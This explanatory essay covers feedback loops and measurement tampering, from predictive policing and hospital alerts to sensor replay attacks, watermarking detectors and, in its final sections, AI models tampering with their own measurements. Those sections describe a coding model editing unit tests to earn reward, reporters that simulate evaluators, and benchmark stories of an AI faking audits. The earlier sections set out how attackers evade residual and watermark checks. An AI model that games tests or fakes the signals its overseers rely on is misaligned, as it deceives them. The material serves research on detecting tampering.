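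Predictive policing, in which software uses past crime data to decide where officers should patrol, is the most closely studied case. Police learn of some crimes from residents' calls and discover others on patrol, so a neighbourhood with more patrols tends to have more recorded crime. Kristian Lum and William Isaac examined the consequences for Oakland, California, in *To predict and serve?* (2016). To estimate drug use without relying on police data, they combined a national survey with a synthetic population that matched the city's demographics. Their estimates suggested that drug use was spread fairly evenly across Oakland, but drug arrests were about 200 times more common in two largely non-white, low-income areas than elsewhere.

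Lum and Isaac then ran the published algorithm of PredPol, a large vendor of policing software, on the police records for every day of 2011. The algorithm would have sent patrols mainly to places already over-represented in the records. Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at roughly twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was about equal between the two groups. To study feedback, the researchers assumed that officers would observe 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those crimes to its data. Its predictions became increasingly concentrated on the places it had already targeted.

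This was a simulation and, as The Markup (2021) notes, did not use predictions that PredPol had issued to a police force. Its survey estimates were based on where people live, but people may buy or use drugs elsewhere. HRDAG, the authors' organisation, replied in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that about 65% of the incidents concerned possession, so homes were a reasonable proxy. It added that the feedback loop would arise even if the starting data were perfectly representative. That is true of the simulation, but the loop depends on officers finding more crime where they patrol more, and the 20% figure was an assumption.

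*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explains the loop with an urn of coloured balls. Each day one officer draws a ball to decide which neighbourhood to visit, red for A or black for B, and then puts it back. If the officer finds a crime that day, another ball of the same colour goes in. The balls represent crime records, so the neighbourhood with more records gets more visits.

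Suppose a visit to A has a 10% chance of finding a crime and a visit to B has an 11% chance. If patrols were allocated in proportion to crime, B would get about 52% of them. In the urn model, B eventually gets them all. When B has 90% of the balls, the chance of adding a ball for B on a given day is 0.9 × 0.11 = 0.099, and the chance of adding one for A is 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.010. About 91% of new balls are therefore for B, slightly more than its existing share. The same is true at every other mixture, so B's share keeps rising. If the two crime rates are equal, the long-run split is random and depends on how many balls of each colour the urn held at the start. In both cases, this happens without anyone falsifying data, since every added ball represents a real crime.

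Ensign and colleagues used figures from Oakland to compare the two neighbourhoods with the most recorded incidents. Their estimates of drug use implied that 56.7% of patrols should have gone to the busier one, but the urn model sent all of them there. Counting residents' reports as well as officers' discoveries reduced the error but did not eliminate it. That result was probably optimistic, because they assumed that residents everywhere report crime at its true rate.

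Ensign and colleagues' correction discards a share of the incidents that officers discover in each area, equal to the share of the time that officers go there. If officers go to B 90% of the time and A 10%, the police drop 90% of the incidents they discover in B and 10% of those in A. The daily chance of adding a record is then 0.9 × 0.11 × 0.1 = 0.0099 for B and 0.1 × 0.10 × 0.9 = 0.0090 for A, a ratio of 11 to 10, which matches the crime rates. They also filtered PredPol's input in this way, without changing the software. In simulations of a year's policing, its predictions were still noisy but fluctuated around the correct ratio.

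The correction works only if officers find crime at its true rate wherever they go. If officers in B search twice as many people per visit as officers in A, B will still appear to have more crime after the correction, because it adjusts only for the number of visits. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution may fail without this assumption and that crime is reported unevenly. The filter also uses the software's own predicted rates to calculate how likely each visit was. If commanders override the software, those rates no longer reflect where officers went.

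### Withholding some alerts at random

Randomization can break the feedback loop between a prediction and its outcome. Ensign and colleagues note that an officer who visited neighbourhoods at random would learn their true crime rates. A hospital can similarly store all of its model's predictions but hide a random selection of alerts from doctors. It can then learn what happens to flagged patients when nobody responds to the alert.

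If the hospital in the example withholds 10 of its 100 alerts from doctors, about 80% of those patients will deteriorate, compared with about 20% of the patients whose alerts doctors saw. The hospital can then tell that the low apparent precision came from successful treatment, which it could not learn from its ordinary records.

However, the estimate is rough, because 8 deteriorations among 10 patients give a 95% confidence interval of about 49% to 94% for the model's precision. Withholding the alerts also harms patients, since treatment would have prevented about 6 of the 8 deteriorations. Withholding 100 alerts and seeing 80 deteriorations would narrow the interval to about 71% to 87%, but about 60 of those deteriorations would have been preventable. If the hospital withheld one alert in ten, it would have to see 10,000 patients to withhold that many.

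Ansari and colleagues warn that withholding alerts may put patients at risk once the alerts have become part of normal care. This objection is weaker before a hospital adopts a model, when nobody knows whether it helps. Ellis and colleagues argue for randomised trials before widespread adoption, citing the kidney-injury trials, in which some patients may have been better off without the alerts. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest randomly assigning whole units or hospitals to use the model or not, but note that trials can be expensive or unethical and can take years, by which time the model may be out of date. Randomisation is therefore easiest to justify before adoption, but a hospital that wants to know whether its model is still accurate has to keep testing it after the alerts have proved useful.

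Ansari and colleagues propose a way to recover the true precision and sensitivity without hiding anything. Their method estimates how much the treatment changes the risk of the outcome, then uses this to work out how many deteriorations the alerts prevented. In the example, the overall rate of deterioration fell by six percentage points, from 10% to 4%. Alerts went to 10% of patients, so the method adds 0.06 ÷ 0.10 = 60 percentage points to the observed precision of 20%, which gives the correct figure of 80%. In simulations, the method's estimates of both measures closely tracked the true values.

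The answer is accurate only if the estimate of the treatment's effect is accurate. If the hospital wrongly believed that treatment had lowered the overall rate by four points, the same formula would give a precision of 60%. Estimating the effect from ordinary records is hard because doctors tend to treat sicker patients, so an analyst has to adjust for every factor that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. Ansari and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can test whether the adjustment is complete. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) argues more generally that monitoring such a model is a question about cause and effect, so the choice between ordinary and experimental data determines which assumptions the analyst has to make.

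### Testing for outcome performativity before deployment

A hospital may not know whether a planned model will affect outcomes. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose a test that researchers can run while still collecting data, before they train a model. The researchers randomly set the prediction for each case to 0 or 1, with equal probability. They then compare the two groups' outcomes using a standard statistical test, such as a chi-squared test. If the outcomes differ by more than chance would explain, the predictions are affecting them.

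Because the predictions come from a coin flip, they are unrelated to a patient's condition, so a difference between the groups has to come from how people responded to the predictions. If a doctor made the predictions instead, patients with a prediction of 1 might deteriorate more often because they were sicker.

Gower-Winter and Krempl derive a formula for the minimum number of cases each group needs in the simplest setting, where the chance of the outcome depends only on the prediction:

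*N* = *χ²* × [2(*α₀* + *α₁*) − (*α₀* + *α₁*)²] ÷ [2(*α₀* − *α₁*)²]

The outcome rates under predictions 0 and 1 are *α₀* and *α₁*, and *χ²* is the significance threshold, which is 3.841 at the usual 5% level. If 10% of patients deteriorate without an alert and 2.5% with one, the formula gives about 80 patients per group. If alerts only reduce the rate from 10% to 9%, it gives about 6,600. These are minimums, because at that size the expected difference only just reaches the threshold and the test would miss the effect about half the time. For an 80% chance of detecting it, a study would need roughly twice as many patients.

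Whatever the budget, some effects are too small to detect, which Gower-Winter and Krempl call *regions of indistinguishability*. In their simulations, even 10,000 cases per group were not enough to reliably detect a difference between two nearly equal rates. A negative result from a small study is therefore weak evidence that a model does not affect outcomes.

The test also assumes that predictions affect everyone in the same way. If an alert helps younger patients and harms older ones to the same degree, the overall rates may match and the test will detect no effect. In medicine, showing doctors random predictions is also ethically worse than withholding alerts, because doctors who trusted them would overlook half of the patients in danger and treat half of those who were well. The approach is easier to defend where wrong predictions do little harm, as in recommending what to watch.

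### Weighting by logged probabilities

A hospital might reduce the harm from withholding by hiding fewer alerts about the patients at greatest risk. The hidden alerts would then no longer be representative, but the hospital can correct for this if it logs the probability with which it withheld each one. *Inverse-probability weighting* counts each observed case in proportion to how unlikely the hospital was to observe it:

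Estimated precision = (1/*n*) × Σ (*Wᵢ* × *Yᵢ* ÷ *qᵢ*)

The sum runs over all *n* alerts. *Wᵢ* is 1 if the hospital withheld alert *i* and 0 if it did not, *Yᵢ* is 1 if the patient deteriorated and 0 otherwise, and *qᵢ* is the logged probability of withholding. If an alert had a one-in-five chance of being withheld and was withheld, its patient counts five times, to also represent the four similar patients whose alerts doctors probably saw.

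Suppose that 60 of the 100 alerts concern lower-risk patients and 40 concern higher-risk ones. The hospital withholds each lower-risk alert with probability 0.20 and each higher-risk alert with probability 0.05. It ends up withholding 12 lower-risk alerts and 2 higher-risk ones, and 8 of the 12 lower-risk patients and both higher-risk patients deteriorate. A plain count gives 10 deteriorations in 14, or 71%. Dividing each group's deteriorations by its probability of being withheld gives 8 ÷ 0.20 + 2 ÷ 0.05 = 80 deteriorations among 100 alerts, which is the true precision of 80%.

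Fewer high-risk patients go without an alert, but the weighting gives each one who does a large influence on the estimate. If one of the two higher-risk patients had recovered, the estimate would have dropped from 80% to 60%. Survey statisticians call this kind of weighting the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. Ensign and colleagues describe their policing correction as a version of it that discards records at random instead of giving them smaller weights.

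Weighting cannot correct for an action that the system never takes. If the hospital always shows alerts about higher-risk patients, *q* is zero for those 40 people and the data contain no example of what happens when doctors don't see the alert. The hospital can still estimate about 40 deteriorations among the 60 lower-risk patients. Without further assumptions, anywhere from none to all of the other 40 patients might have deteriorated, so the model's precision could be anything from 40% to 80%. Likewise, a bank that never lends to a certain group cannot use its own loan data to learn whether members of that group would repay.

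The calculation also depends on probabilities logged by the system being audited. Suppose a bug makes the software withhold lower-risk alerts with probability 0.10 while it continues to log 0.20. It would then withhold about 6 of these alerts instead of 12, and about 4 of those 6 patients would deteriorate. The estimate becomes 4 ÷ 0.20 + 2 ÷ 0.05 = 60, which gives a plausible but wrong precision of 60%. An auditor could catch this by comparing the number of alerts withheld with the number expected from the logged probabilities.

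Counting the hidden alerts would not reveal that the software had chosen the wrong patients. If it hid alerts about the 12 sickest people in the lower-risk group, all 12 might deteriorate, and the estimated precision would rise to 100% while the number of hidden alerts stayed as expected. A programming error could cause this as easily as deliberate falsification. To rule it out, someone outside the team that runs the model could draw the random numbers in advance and keep the list, so that the auditor could compare the alerts the hospital hid with the ones it was supposed to hide.

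## Testing whether a sensor is reporting the real state of the world

A hospital that withholds alerts at random still has to trust its record of which patients deteriorated. Industrial plants have a similar problem with their instruments, because somebody may feed the control room old readings from normal operation instead of current ones. Engineers call this *replay*. In *TRUST Security Seminar*, Sinopoli compares it to intruders recording a security video and playing it back during a break-in.

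The best-known case is Stuxnet, a computer worm that came to light in 2010 and damaged centrifuges at a uranium enrichment plant in Iran. *Dynamic Watermarking* (Satchidanandan and Kumar, 2016) reports that Stuxnet recorded the plant's sensor values for 21 seconds before each attack, then replayed them in a loop while it issued harmful commands. Because the replayed values were real measurements from the same plant, with the usual levels and noise, the operators and the alarm software received readings that looked like normal operation.

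If an attacker replays a short recording of sensor readings in a loop, software could detect the repetition by comparing each stretch of readings with earlier ones, because real noise almost never repeats exactly. This would fail if the recording were longer than the attack, because no part of it would repeat. Stale readings can also occur without an attacker, for example when a data server loses contact with a sensor and keeps supplying the last value it received.

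### Comparing sensors with one another

Many machines measure the same quantity in several ways. A ground vehicle, for instance, can work out its speed from the rotation of each wheel and from GPS. *Sensor Attack Detection in the Presence of Transient Faults* (Park, Ivanov and colleagues, 2015) uses this redundancy to look for false readings. Each sensor has an error bound, so a reading of 1.0 metres per second with a bound of 0.2 means the true speed is between 0.8 and 1.2. If two sensors' ranges don't overlap, at least one of them is wrong.

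A single disagreement between sensors may be harmless, because wheels slip on snow and GPS fails in tunnels. Park and colleagues therefore allowed each sensor a certain number of errors in a window of recent readings. In one setting, the left wheel's sensor could be off by more than 0.195 m/s in up to 11 of 50 readings, and GPS could be off by more than 0.19 m/s in up to 9. The alarm went off if the two differed by more than 0.385 m/s in more than 20 of 50 readings, or about five seconds of driving.

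To identify the bad sensor, the method needs at least three sensors and a limit on how many can be bad. If at most one of three sensors is bad and GPS keeps disagreeing with both wheel sensors, GPS must be the bad one, because otherwise both wheel sensors would be bad.

Park and colleagues tested the method on recordings from 17 drives of a small electric vehicle, after adding false readings to the data from one of its three sensors. With the 50-reading window, the method detected a constant error of 0.8 m/s in 100% of checks and a random error of up to 0.8 m/s in 93.3%, with no false alarms on the original data. It never detected an attacker who knew the other sensors' readings and chose false values to fit them. To stay undetected, however, this attacker must keep the false reading within about 0.4 m/s of the others most of the time. Redundancy therefore limits the size of a hidden error,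 provided the other sensors are right.

Sensors that share a cause of error do not corroborate one another. On snow, both drive wheels may spin faster than the vehicle is moving, so their sensors give the same wrong speed. Suppose each sensor's error has a variance of 1, and half of that comes from a shared cause, such as a faulty calibration file. Averaging four sensors reduces the variance to 0.625, but averaging a hundred only reduces it to 0.505, because averaging doesn't reduce the shared half. Comparing the sensors doesn't reveal the shared error either, because subtracting one reading from another cancels it.

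Sensors can fail together for reasons that are hard to anticipate. In *PhyFuzz*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) exposed sensors to sound, laser light and electromagnetic signals, and found 46 vulnerabilities in 13 sensors of nine types. Sound at the right frequency can make the moving parts of an accelerometer vibrate, which disturbs its measurements. Two accelerometers of the same model probably resonate at similar frequencies, so one loudspeaker might distort the readings of both. Sensors that work on different physical principles are less likely to fail together.

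### Comparing a reading with a prediction

An operator can also check whether readings are physically consistent. If a gauge shows the tank in the valve example losing 40 litres a minute while the flow meter shows zero, then one of the instruments is wrong or liquid is leaving by another route. A *residual test* makes this kind of check systematic. It uses a model of the plant to predict each reading, then calculates the residual, which is the difference between the actual reading and the prediction:

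*r*[*t*+1] = *z*[*t*+1] − (*a* × *z*[*t*] + *b* × *u*[*t*])

Here *z* is the reading, *u* is the command, *a* is how much of the current flow carries over to the next moment, and *b* is how strongly a command changes the flow. If the model is right and the sensor is working, the residual contains only noise.

Suppose the noise has a variance of 9, or a standard deviation of 3 litres a minute. A common detector squares the residual and divides it by the variance, so a residual of 3 scores 1 and a residual of 12 scores 16. In tests on a motor, *DynaMark* (Aftabi, Hanchate and colleagues, 2025) set the threshold so that normal operation would cause a false alarm on about one reading in 200. In the flow example, if the noise follows a bell curve, the same false-alarm rate gives a threshold score of about 7.9, or a residual of 8.4 litres a minute.

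Replayed readings can pass this test because the recording contains normal noise, and a controller that treats the old readings as current will issue much the same commands as before. In some plants, however, replay can be detected. Satchidanandan and Kumar cite an earlier result that a plant is vulnerable only if a certain matrix, which combines the dynamics of the plant, the controller and the predictor, is stable. Stability here means, roughly, that any initial mismatch between the predictor and the recording dies away.

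An attacker who controls the sensor may not need a recording. The controller's commands depend on the readings it receives, so an attacker who supplies those readings and knows the control rule can calculate each command. The attacker can then simulate the plant, add random noise with a variance of 9, and report the result. The residuals will look normal whatever the real plant is doing. Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues likewise conclude in *Active Detection for Exposing Intelligent Attacks in Control Systems* that passive detection can be ineffective against adversaries who know the model and can access some of the plant's inputs and outputs.

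Liu, Ning and Reiter described a general form of this limit in 2009, for the meters that operators use to estimate the state of an electricity grid. The readings are *z* = *Hx* + noise, where *x* is the true state and the matrix *H* describes how the state determines each reading. The operator calculates an estimate *x̂* and checks the residual *z* − *Hx̂*. If an attacker adds *Hc* to the readings, for any vector *c*, the estimate moves to *x̂* + *c*. The new residual is *z* + *Hc* − *H*(*x̂* + *c*), which equals the old one.

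For example, suppose a pipe carries 40 litres a minute and splits into two branches that carry 25 and 15. If the meter on the main pipe falsely shows 30, the readings no longer add up. But if the meter on the first branch also shows 15 instead of 25, the readings balance again and the residual is zero. An accidental fault could have the same effect if it changed both readings by the same amount. If somebody else secures any two of the three meters, a false reading on the third will make the figures disagree.

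*False data injection attacks in control systems* (Mo and Sinopoli, 2010) studies the problem in plants that change over time, where an attacker must design a sequence of false readings that does not trigger the failure detector.

### Adding a secret signal to the command

An operator can make readings harder to fake by adding a small random change, called a *probing signal*, to each command and checking whether the readings respond to it. Control engineers call this physical or dynamic watermarking. Satchidanandan and Kumar trace it to work by Mo and Sinopoli that began with *Secure control against replay attacks* (2009).

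The command becomes *u*[*t*] = *g*[*t*] + *e*[*t*], where *g* is the control rule's output and *e* is the probing signal. Others may know the typical size of the signal's random changes, but only the *actuator*, the device that carries out the command, has access to their actual values. Suppose the signal has variance 1, the noise still has variance 9, and *b* is 1. The detector calculates the residual as though the command had been *g* alone. For a working sensor, this residual is the probing signal plus the noise.

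Satchidanandan and Kumar propose two tests, and readings must pass both. The first takes the average square of the residual, which should be 1 + 9 = 10. The second subtracts the known probing signal from the residual before squaring and averaging, and the result should be 9.

| Source of the readings | Average square of the residual | Average square after subtracting the signal |
|---|---|---|
| Working sensor | 10 | 9 |
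| Replay of readings from an earlier probed period | 10 | 11 |
| Simulation with noise of variance 9 | 9 | 10 |
| Simulation with noise of variance 8 | 8 | 9 |

A replay fails the second test because the old readings contain the response to an old signal, so subtracting the current, unrelated signal adds variation instead of removing it. An attacker who simulates the plant can choose a noise level that passes either test alone, but can't pass both unless the simulated readings are correlated with the secret signal.

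An attacker might instead start from the true reading and alter it. Satchidanandan and Kumar prove that this also fails in the long run. If the readings pass both tests over unlimited time, the average squared distortion the attacker adds to the noise must be zero. In a stable plant, the average squared difference between the reported and true values is then zero as well. The attacker can see only the sum of the noise and the response to the signal, so altering one disturbs the other. Satchidanandan and Kumar extend the guarantee to plants with several sensors, all of which may be malicious and working together.

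The guarantee applies to long-run averages, so it permits isolated false readings. Suppose the valve stuck open at 14:05 and the sensor showed zero flow once, when the true flow was 40 litres a minute. In a log of a million readings, that reading would change the average squares by only a few thousandths. A residual test on that single reading would also miss the error, because the controller had just commanded the valve to close and the model predicted zero. Passing the probing tests throughout March is evidence that the sensor was generally working, but it doesn't verify each reading.

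### What the guarantee assumes

Satchidanandan and Kumar assume that the actuator is honest, that nobody tampers with messages between the parts of the plant, and that the operator knows how the plant responds to commands. Their model is linear and doesn't change over time, although they acknowledge that practical systems are almost certainly non-linear. *Detecting Generalized Replay Attacks via Time-Varying Dynamic Watermarking* (2019) extends the method to linear systems that change over time, such as models of autonomous vehicles, and *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* (2026) addresses non-linear systems. Software tasks have no comparable equations of motion, and some researchers have instead looked for signs of false measurements in an AI model's internal states.

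The strength of the guarantee also varies between methods. *Dynamic Watermarking for General LTI Systems* (2017) contrasts two earlier groups of tests. The first group detects particular attacks on a wide range of linear plants, with a certain error rate. The second gives the zero-average guarantee against attacks in general, but only for particular kinds of plant. The paper proves this guarantee for general linear plants, but only under specific attacks.

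A secret signal also does not protect against every attacker who knows the model. *A Moving Target Defense for Securing Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) warns that such attackers can defeat watermarking by adding false values to the readings. For example, an attacker might open a hidden bypass that adds 10 litres a minute to the flow, then subtract 10 from every true reading. The reported flow would still respond to the probing signal, so it would pass the test. Satchidanandan and Kumar's theorem does not cover this attack because it assumes that only the honest actuator's commands and ordinary noise affect the flow.

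### How many readings the test needs

The same idea can be used in a correlation test. *Simulation and Real-World Evaluation of Attack Detection Schemes* (2018) describes detectors that measure the correlation between the residual and the probing signal. With a signal variance of 1 and a noise variance of 9, the expected correlation for a working sensor is 1 ÷ √(1 + 9), or about 0.32. For replayed readings, the expected correlation is zero because the old noise and the old signal are unrelated to the current signal.

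Unrelated data still show some correlation by chance. With *n* readings, the standard error of that correlation is about 1 ÷ √*n*. For 90 readings it is 0.105, so the expected correlation of 0.32 is three standard errors above zero. At one reading a second, the test takes a minute and a half.

At that length, if the operator sets the threshold halfway, at 0.16, about 7% of replays would pass and about 5% of working sensors would fail. With 360 readings, both rates would drop to around 0.1% or less.

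A stronger signal needs fewer readings but disturbs the plant more. For a stable plant with a simple feedback rule, Satchidanandan and Kumar show that the average squared deviation is proportional to the noise variance plus the variance of the signal's effect. This gives the following figures for the example:

| Variance of the probing signal | Expected correlation | Readings needed for three standard errors | Increase in flow variance |
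|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.16 | 333 | 3% |
| 1 | 0.32 | 90 | 11% |
| 4 | 0.55 | 30 | 44% |

Operators who care more about steady flow than quick detection would choose a weak probing signal. Mo, Chabukswar and Sinopoli (2014), in *Detecting Integrity Attacks on SCADA Systems*, explicitly trade some control performance for a better chance of detecting an attack. Later methods reduce the loss of performance by probing only at intervals or by adjusting the signal as evidence accumulates.

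Correlation also doesn't measure calibration. If every reading is 10 litres a minute too low, its correlation with the probing signal is unchanged. The two average-square tests would detect that error if the model of the plant were correct. But engineers often fit the model to readings from the same sensor, and the fitted model may then include the error as normal behaviour.

### Recent experiments

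Aftabi and colleagues trained a program to keep the probing signal weak in normal operation and strengthen it when readings looked suspicious. They tested it on a physical stepper motor, a type common in 3D printers. The simulated attacker replayed old position measurements while reversing the motor's control signal. The detector's estimated probability of an attack reached 1 within five samples.

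The paper's tests on a software emulation of a Siemens machine-tool controller show how much the trade-off matters. After a replay began, the standard version of the program raised an alarm about 69% of the time. A version trained only for confident detection raised it 99.8% of the time, but degraded control about 100 times as much in normal operation. A version trained only to save energy raised it less than 5% of the time.

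Assuming a fixed linear model also made detection worse. Aftabi and colleagues emulated the motor, which responds differently at different speeds, to compare their program with an existing adaptive method that fits a single linear model. The existing method settled on signals so weak that it almost never raised an alarm.

Some of the same researchers then applied the approach to cameras. In *Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers*, Parameshwaran, Aftabi and colleagues (2026) simulated a robot arm that reaches for a target while avoiding a moving human arm. No simple equation describes how a command should change a camera image, so they trained a neural network to predict a compressed version of the next images. The detector compares these predictions with the images that arrive.

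With the probing signal, the detector identified the replay in 29 of 30 episodes, after a median delay of 1.23 seconds. In the other episode, it raised an alarm before the replay started. Without the signal, it detected none of the 30. The arm came within 3 centimetres of the human arm in 20 of 30 episodes without an automatic stop, and in none of 30 when the researchers made it stop automatically after a sustained alarm.

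The detector also raised false alarms in 6 of 30 episodes without a replay. At that rate, if one episode in 100 involved a replay, the detector would raise about 20 false alarms for every real one. Auditors could use such an alarm as a reason to look more closely, but not as proof of tampering. The researchers ran the test in simulation and assumed that the attacker could not observe the probing signal.

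### Keeping the signal from the audited system

These experiments assume the controller is trustworthy and test only the sensor. In an audit, the controller is also under suspicion and may be able to alter the readings. If it generates the probing signal or can read it, passing the test is weak evidence that the readings are real. Its software could simulate the plant with noise of variance 9 and add the response to the current signal. The two average squares would then be 10 and 9, and the correlation would be 0.32, the same as for a working sensor.

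Another party therefore has to inject the signal and keep it secret. An auditor might fit a sealed device between the controller and the valve's motor that adds random changes after the controller has issued its command. The auditor should also collect each reading before the controller could learn the corresponding change, because a controller that could hold readings back for an hour might obtain the signal and rewrite them to match.

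The controller might also learn the signal from other instruments. For example, a position sensor on the valve's motor would show each change with little of the noise that hides it in the flow. The auditor would also have to watch the pump and any other equipment the controller can use to change the flow. Otherwise the controller could alter the flow and subtract the change from the readings, as in the bypass example.

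To find out whether the valve was closed at 14:05, the auditor could run the pump briefly at a time the controller couldn't predict. If the valve were open, liquid would flow. The auditor would need to read the flow from an independent meter, because the controller could report zero whether the valve was open or shut. Probing the valve's commands would be a poor test, because even small movements could let liquid through a valve that was supposed to stay shut, and they might not change the flow at all if the controller had stopped the pump.

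## Measurement tampering by trained models

Software tasks lack the equations that probing signals rely on. Developers often judge a coding model, a language model that writes software, with *unit tests*. These short programs run a piece of code on chosen inputs and check the results. The model may be able to edit the tests.

Suppose developers train a coding model by reinforcement learning and reward it whenever every test passes. On one difficult task, the model makes 1,000 attempts. It writes correct code in 50 of them. In another 100, it leaves the code broken and edits the tests so that they always pass. All 150 attempts receive the same reward, so training makes both behaviours more likely, although two-thirds of the rewarded attempts were failures. This can happen without the model planning to deceive anyone, because the reward depends only on the test results. The Alignment Research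 Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* warns that if tampering with sensors is easier than achieving the goal, developers may inadvertently build powerful systems that find creative ways to corrupt their measurements.

Editing the tests is an example of *measurement tampering*, which means making measurements indicate a good outcome that did not occur. It differs from the hospital feedback loops, where treatment changed the real outcome and the records described it correctly. It also differs from an accidental sensor error, such as a test program that crashes and records a pass regardless of what the model wrote.

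A poorly chosen measure is a separate problem from tampering. Suppose the task is to write a function that adds two numbers, and the tests check only that 1 and 1 give 2 and that 2 and 2 give 4. A function that doubles its first input passes both. The tests worked as designed but covered too few cases, so the developers can fix the problem by adding more. Adding tests helps less when the model can edit the new ones too.

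In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) use "measurement tampering" only for cases where several measurements are wrong together, though they are robust enough that this would not happen by chance. They say such a failure requires some "intention", but their detection methods look for the false result, not a motive.

### The guarded diamond

Much of the research on this problem starts from a thought experiment in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). A building called the SmartVault protects a diamond with a large array of sensors and machinery. The owner can watch the room through a camera but can't operate the machinery, so an AI does it. The AI contains a *predictor*, which predicts what the camera will show next from the footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions. People judge the predicted footage, and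 the AI searches for actions whose footage they would rate highly.

Many of these sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One of them might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the predicted footage would look just as good. Christiano and colleagues think it is sensible to install many independent sensors but don't want to rely on them. A sufficiently sophisticated plan might defeat all the sensors, and an owner who has to keep adding sensors to protect against the security system itself is already in a dangerous position.

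In the hardest case, every sensor reads as it would if the diamond were safe. Let *Y* be 1 if the diamond is in the vault and 0 if it is not, and let *s* be the final readings of all the sensors. Because *s* is the same either way, Zhao's lemma about identical records applies, and nobody can work out *Y* from *s* alone. However, the predictor calculated *s* from *x*, the earlier footage and the planned actions. To predict that the camera would still show a diamond after a theft, it presumably had to represent the tampering somewhere in its calculations. The overseer therefore wants to know

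Pr*ₘ*(*Y* = 1 | *x*),

the probability that the diamond is safe according to the model's own representation of the world. *Eliciting latent knowledge*, or ELK, is the problem of training a model to report this. A forum post, *some hacky elk ideas*, adds that only the readings after the tampering need to be identical. Earlier readings may contain signs that lead the predictor to expect tampering, but people don't know which signs to look for.

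A solution would give the overseer the model's best guess, which could still be wrong. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes a *truthful* answer, which matches the world, from an *honest* one, which gives the value the model considers most probable. If a weather station's wind gauge jams at zero and the model has no evidence of the fault, "no wind" may be an honest answer even on a windy day.

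### Why training on easy questions may not be enough

One approach is to add a component called a *reporter* to the predictor, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" Developers would train it on simple cases where people are sure of the answer, then use it on cases that people can't follow. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training might produce. A *direct translator* converts the predictor's representation into an answer. A *human simulator* gives the answer that it predicts a person would reach from the footage and the actions.

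Suppose the AI has replaced the diamond with a perfect glass copy. The predictor's representation gives a 2% probability that the diamond is safe, while a person watching the video would put it at 99%. Asked whether the diamond is safe, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes". In the simple cases used for training, the person is always right, so the two reporters give the same answers and earn the same score. If people mislabel some of the training cases, the human simulator scores better, because it reproduces their mistakes.

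Friedl and colleagues formalized this argument as a theorem. They consider agents that are *robustly capable*, meaning that they choose the best available action under every change in conditions. Suppose the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other conditions. If the training method doesn't favor any of the agents that are robustly capable on the training cases over the others, it may produce one that simulates the evaluator instead of an honest one. A second theorem shows that if the evaluator's mistakes during training follow a pattern the agent can learn, every robustly capable agent simulates the evaluator.

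The first theorem shows that perfect feedback on a model's answers cannot guarantee honesty. It doesn't establish how often training would go wrong, and it doesn't rule out methods that use something besides the model's behaviour. Friedl and colleagues suggest feedback based on interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, but do not offer a solution.

### A benchmark with real and fake positives

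Roger and colleagues at Redwood Research ran the first experiments that tried to use the ideas in this theoretical work. They built four text datasets in which each example has several measurements and a true outcome. The *trusted set* represents cases that people understand well enough to rule out tampering, so its measurements always match the outcome. The *untrusted set* is broader and harder, and some of its examples contain tampering. An untrusted example whose measurements are all good is a *real positive* if the outcome is also good and a *fake positive* if the outcome is bad.

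A detector has to tell real positives from fake ones without seeing the true outcome of any untrusted example during training. Roger and colleagues withheld those outcomes from the detectors and used them for scoring. They also trained a "ground truth" probe on them to estimate the best score a detector could achieve.

*Diamond in a vault* consists of short Python programs in which a "protector" and a "robber" alter a list that initially contains a diamond. Three measurements check the list's maximum shine, its maximum hardness and whether its printed description includes the word "Diamond". In one fake positive, the robber removes the diamond but leaves a rock that is just as hard, and the protector has overwritten the code that reports shine and the description. The training data have 5,000 trusted examples and 20,000 untrusted ones, of which 10% are fake positives and 40% real positives.

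For *generated stories*, GPT-4 wrote about an AI that plans to meet a profit target. An auditor in each story checks the bank's website, phones the bank and examines the transactions. In some stories, the AI plans to fake all three, for instance by building a copy of the website and imitating voices on the phone. No story describes how the plan turned out, so GPT-4 also supplied the auditor's findings and the "true" outcome.

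*Text properties* is much more artificial. Each example contains a passage and a list of conditions, such as "the passage includes an example", with instructions for rewriting the passage if a condition holds. The instructions for the last condition always call for expressions of joy, some predictions and a film reference, and the measurements check whether the rewritten passage contains these. A fake positive occurs when the last condition does not hold but other conditions lead to similar changes.

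In the *function correctness* dataset, the task is to determine whether code does what its description requires. The measurements are the results of 5 to 10 tests, and the trusted examples are functions of four lines or fewer. No code in the dataset edits a test, so the fake positives, such as a function that doubles its first input, are closer to the result of a poorly chosen measure than to tampering.

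In all four datasets, the researchers arranged the false measurements themselves. No model had learned to tamper.

### How the detectors work

Every method starts with a language model that can predict the measurements. The simplest baseline trains it only on trusted examples, in the hope that it will learn to recognise the outcome and not just good measurements. Another trains it to predict measurements on both trusted and untrusted examples, and relies on it being more confident when nothing unusual has happened.

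The other methods mostly use a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal state. As the model processes an example, it produces a long list of numbers, *h*, called an embedding. The probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

score = *w* · *h* + *b*

Researchers adjust the weights *w* and the constant *b* until the score separates two groups of examples. They leave the model itself unchanged.

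**Probing for evidence of tampering** relies on examples where the measurements disagree. If the shine reading is good but the hardness reading is bad, someone has probably tampered with one of them. Researchers train the probe to distinguish these untrusted examples from trusted ones, where the measurements always agree, and then apply it to untrusted examples where every measurement is good. The method works if successful tampering looks similar inside the model to partly successful tampering.

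**Dirtiness probing** trains the probe to separate trusted positives from untrusted positives. The untrusted positives include both real and fake ones, which makes many of the labels unhelpful. The method may still work if fake positives are stranger than real ones, because the probe should then be more confident that they are untrusted.

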